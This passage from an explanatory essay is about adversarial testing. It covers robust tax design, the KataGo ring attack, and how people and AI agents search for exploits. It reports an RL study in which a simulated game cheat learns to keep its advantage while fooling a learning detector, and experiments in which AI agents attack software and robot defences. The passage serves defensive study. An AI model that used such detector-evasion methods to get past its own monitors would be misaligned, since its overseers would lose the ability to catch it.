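Here $x_0$ is the tax policy, $X(x_0)$ is the set of responses that taxpayers might settle into, and $u_0$ is the result for the designer, such as the general welfare. In the merchants' example, the worst case is 6 with the flat fee and 0 with the matched records, so this method chooses the fee. To allow for taxpayers who make mistakes or whose goals differ slightly from what the designer assumes, Zhao and colleagues enlarge the set to include responses that a taxpayer could improve on slightly. Finding the worst response is very hard in general, but they prove that a fast algorithm can come within a known factor of it in a class of well-behaved games.

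In a simulated economy with trade and barter, their tax policy raised welfare by up to 15%, even with simulated taxpayers that were not used in training. This is stronger evidence of robustness than many simulations provide, but a real accountant who knows the tax code could still act in ways that the training did not cover. The designer does not need to predict behaviour exactly, but must specify which actions the simulated taxpayers can take.

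In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for ESP Cheater Simulation*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) simulated players who cheat in online games by using software that shows them hidden information, such as enemies behind walls. Game companies have few reliable examples of this cheating to learn from, because cheaters rarely admit it and a lucky honest player can look guilty. Simulation avoids this problem because the designer knows who is cheating.

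Park and colleagues simulated a cheat in blackjack and in a simple maze with items to collect. The cheat combines two policies, one that plays honestly and one that sees everything, and learns when to favour each. It is trained to score well while receiving a low probability of cheating from a detector that examines the record of each game. The cheat and the detector take turns to improve.

A fixed detector was easy to exploit. At the same risk of detection, the cheat earned more against it than against one that kept learning. Among fixed detectors, one that examined every move did hardly better than one that looked only at the length of the game or the final score, but it was clearly the best when the detectors kept learning.

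Even after continued training, the cheat could reduce the detector's score to 0.6 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) and still keep 30–40% of the advantage of open cheating. In blackjack, an honest player lost about 0.03 per game on average and an open cheat won 0.70, so a careful cheat would win roughly 0.2. Park and colleagues suggest looking for patterns across many games, since a small advantage adds up.

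They also say that someone should check how closely these simulated players resemble real ones. The simulated cheat sees the exact probability the detector assigns to it, while a real cheat learns only whether he has been banned. But a real cheat can open a new account after a ban or watch the hidden information on a friend's screen, and the simulated one can only switch between its two ways of playing.

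### When people search with machines too

The expert who beat KataGo learned the ring attack by reading the game records of a program that had found it. Other people can use automated search in the same way, and language models make this possible where the moves are words, forms and phone calls. For example, an applicant who wouldn't have thought of raising her credit limits can ask a model for ten ways to lower her credit utilization ratio.

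Recent experiments with AI agents on both sides suggest how such a contest might go. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), agents repeatedly rewrote programs that attack or defend a humanoid robot. The defenders repaired specific failures, and later attacks targeted those repairs. In 90 trials with attacks that had succeeded against an undefended robot, the defended robot reached its goal only 11 times. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) uses a similar design for ordinary software, in which the attacking agent sees each repair and tries again. The attacker wins a round if the repair fails to stop the attack or breaks the program. This scoring would also suit a bank's repairs, because a rule that stops every fraud by refusing everyone has also failed. Both experiments tested agents on technical systems, so they are only indirect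 evidence about ordinary people with a chatbot.

The designer can run the same search before her opponents do. Suppose that 50 tricks work against a credit score, and that one search with a language model has a 10% chance of finding each one. If the bank runs 20 searches and blocks everything it finds, about six tricks remain on average. An applicant who then runs one search has a 46% chance of finding at least one remaining trick. If five applicants run one search each and share what they find, the chance rises to 92%.

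This calculation assumes that all tricks are equally easy to find and that every search is independent. An applicant who uses the same model as the bank will probably get many of the ideas that the bank has already blocked. A newer model may produce different ideas, so the bank should repeat its search when better models come out.

The bank can also test its ideas more easily than applicants can, because it can run a copy of its own program as often as it likes, while an applicant may have to apply and be refused each time they try an idea. This advantage shrinks if outsiders can practise on a similar program. The ring adversary won 6.1% of its games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, even though it had trained only on KataGo. People who learned the method from its games did much better.

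### Machines and people as testers

Go allows a fair comparison of what human and machine testers find, because both had years to look. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the ring or the early pass before the trained adversaries did. Human players look for good moves, and a ring attack requires moves that would lose against any sensible opponent. Once people knew about rings, however, online players found further versions, while each adversary tended to keep repeating one version that worked. KataGo's developer added the players' versions to its training.

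Human testers are better than simulated opponents at making moves that the simulation doesn't include. In the newsroom trial, a journalist forged board minutes. A simulated customer could have done the same only if its designer had allowed it to produce documents as well as request snacks. Human testers know how offices, families and banks work without anyone having to program that in.

Training the ring adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on a single graphics processor, or about $53,000 at an assumed dollar an hour. The expert who copied its method needed only game records and his own time, but a company that wants thousands of attempts on every new version of its agent can't hire enough players as skilled as he is. A program can repeat an attack overnight after each change to the agent, which is useful because a new repair may undo an earlier one.

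Unlike a person, a generated opponent pursues its goal without getting bored, embarrassed or afraid of the police. The Kenyan participants did much less damage than a perfect optimiser would have, so a bank that sets its prevention budget by how often simulated applicants succeed may spend too much. Generated opponents can also exploit quirks of the test. The early-pass attack depended on the scoring rules for computer Go and revealed little about how KataGo judges a position. A designer should therefore use generated opponents to find what can go wrong and how badly, and use records of real people to estimate how often it will.

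Using both kinds of tester also lets her estimate roughly how many tricks both have missed. Suppose human testers find 20 tricks, automated search finds 30, and six are on both lists. The search has found six of the 20 human tricks, or 30%. If it has also found 30% of all tricks, there are about 100 in total. The two lists together contain 44, so about 56 remain unfound. The true number is probably higher, because some tricks are easy for everyone to find, which makes the lists overlap more than they would by chance. The estimate also leaves out tricks that neither kind of tester could have found, such as one that depends on a broker who hasn't opened for business yet.
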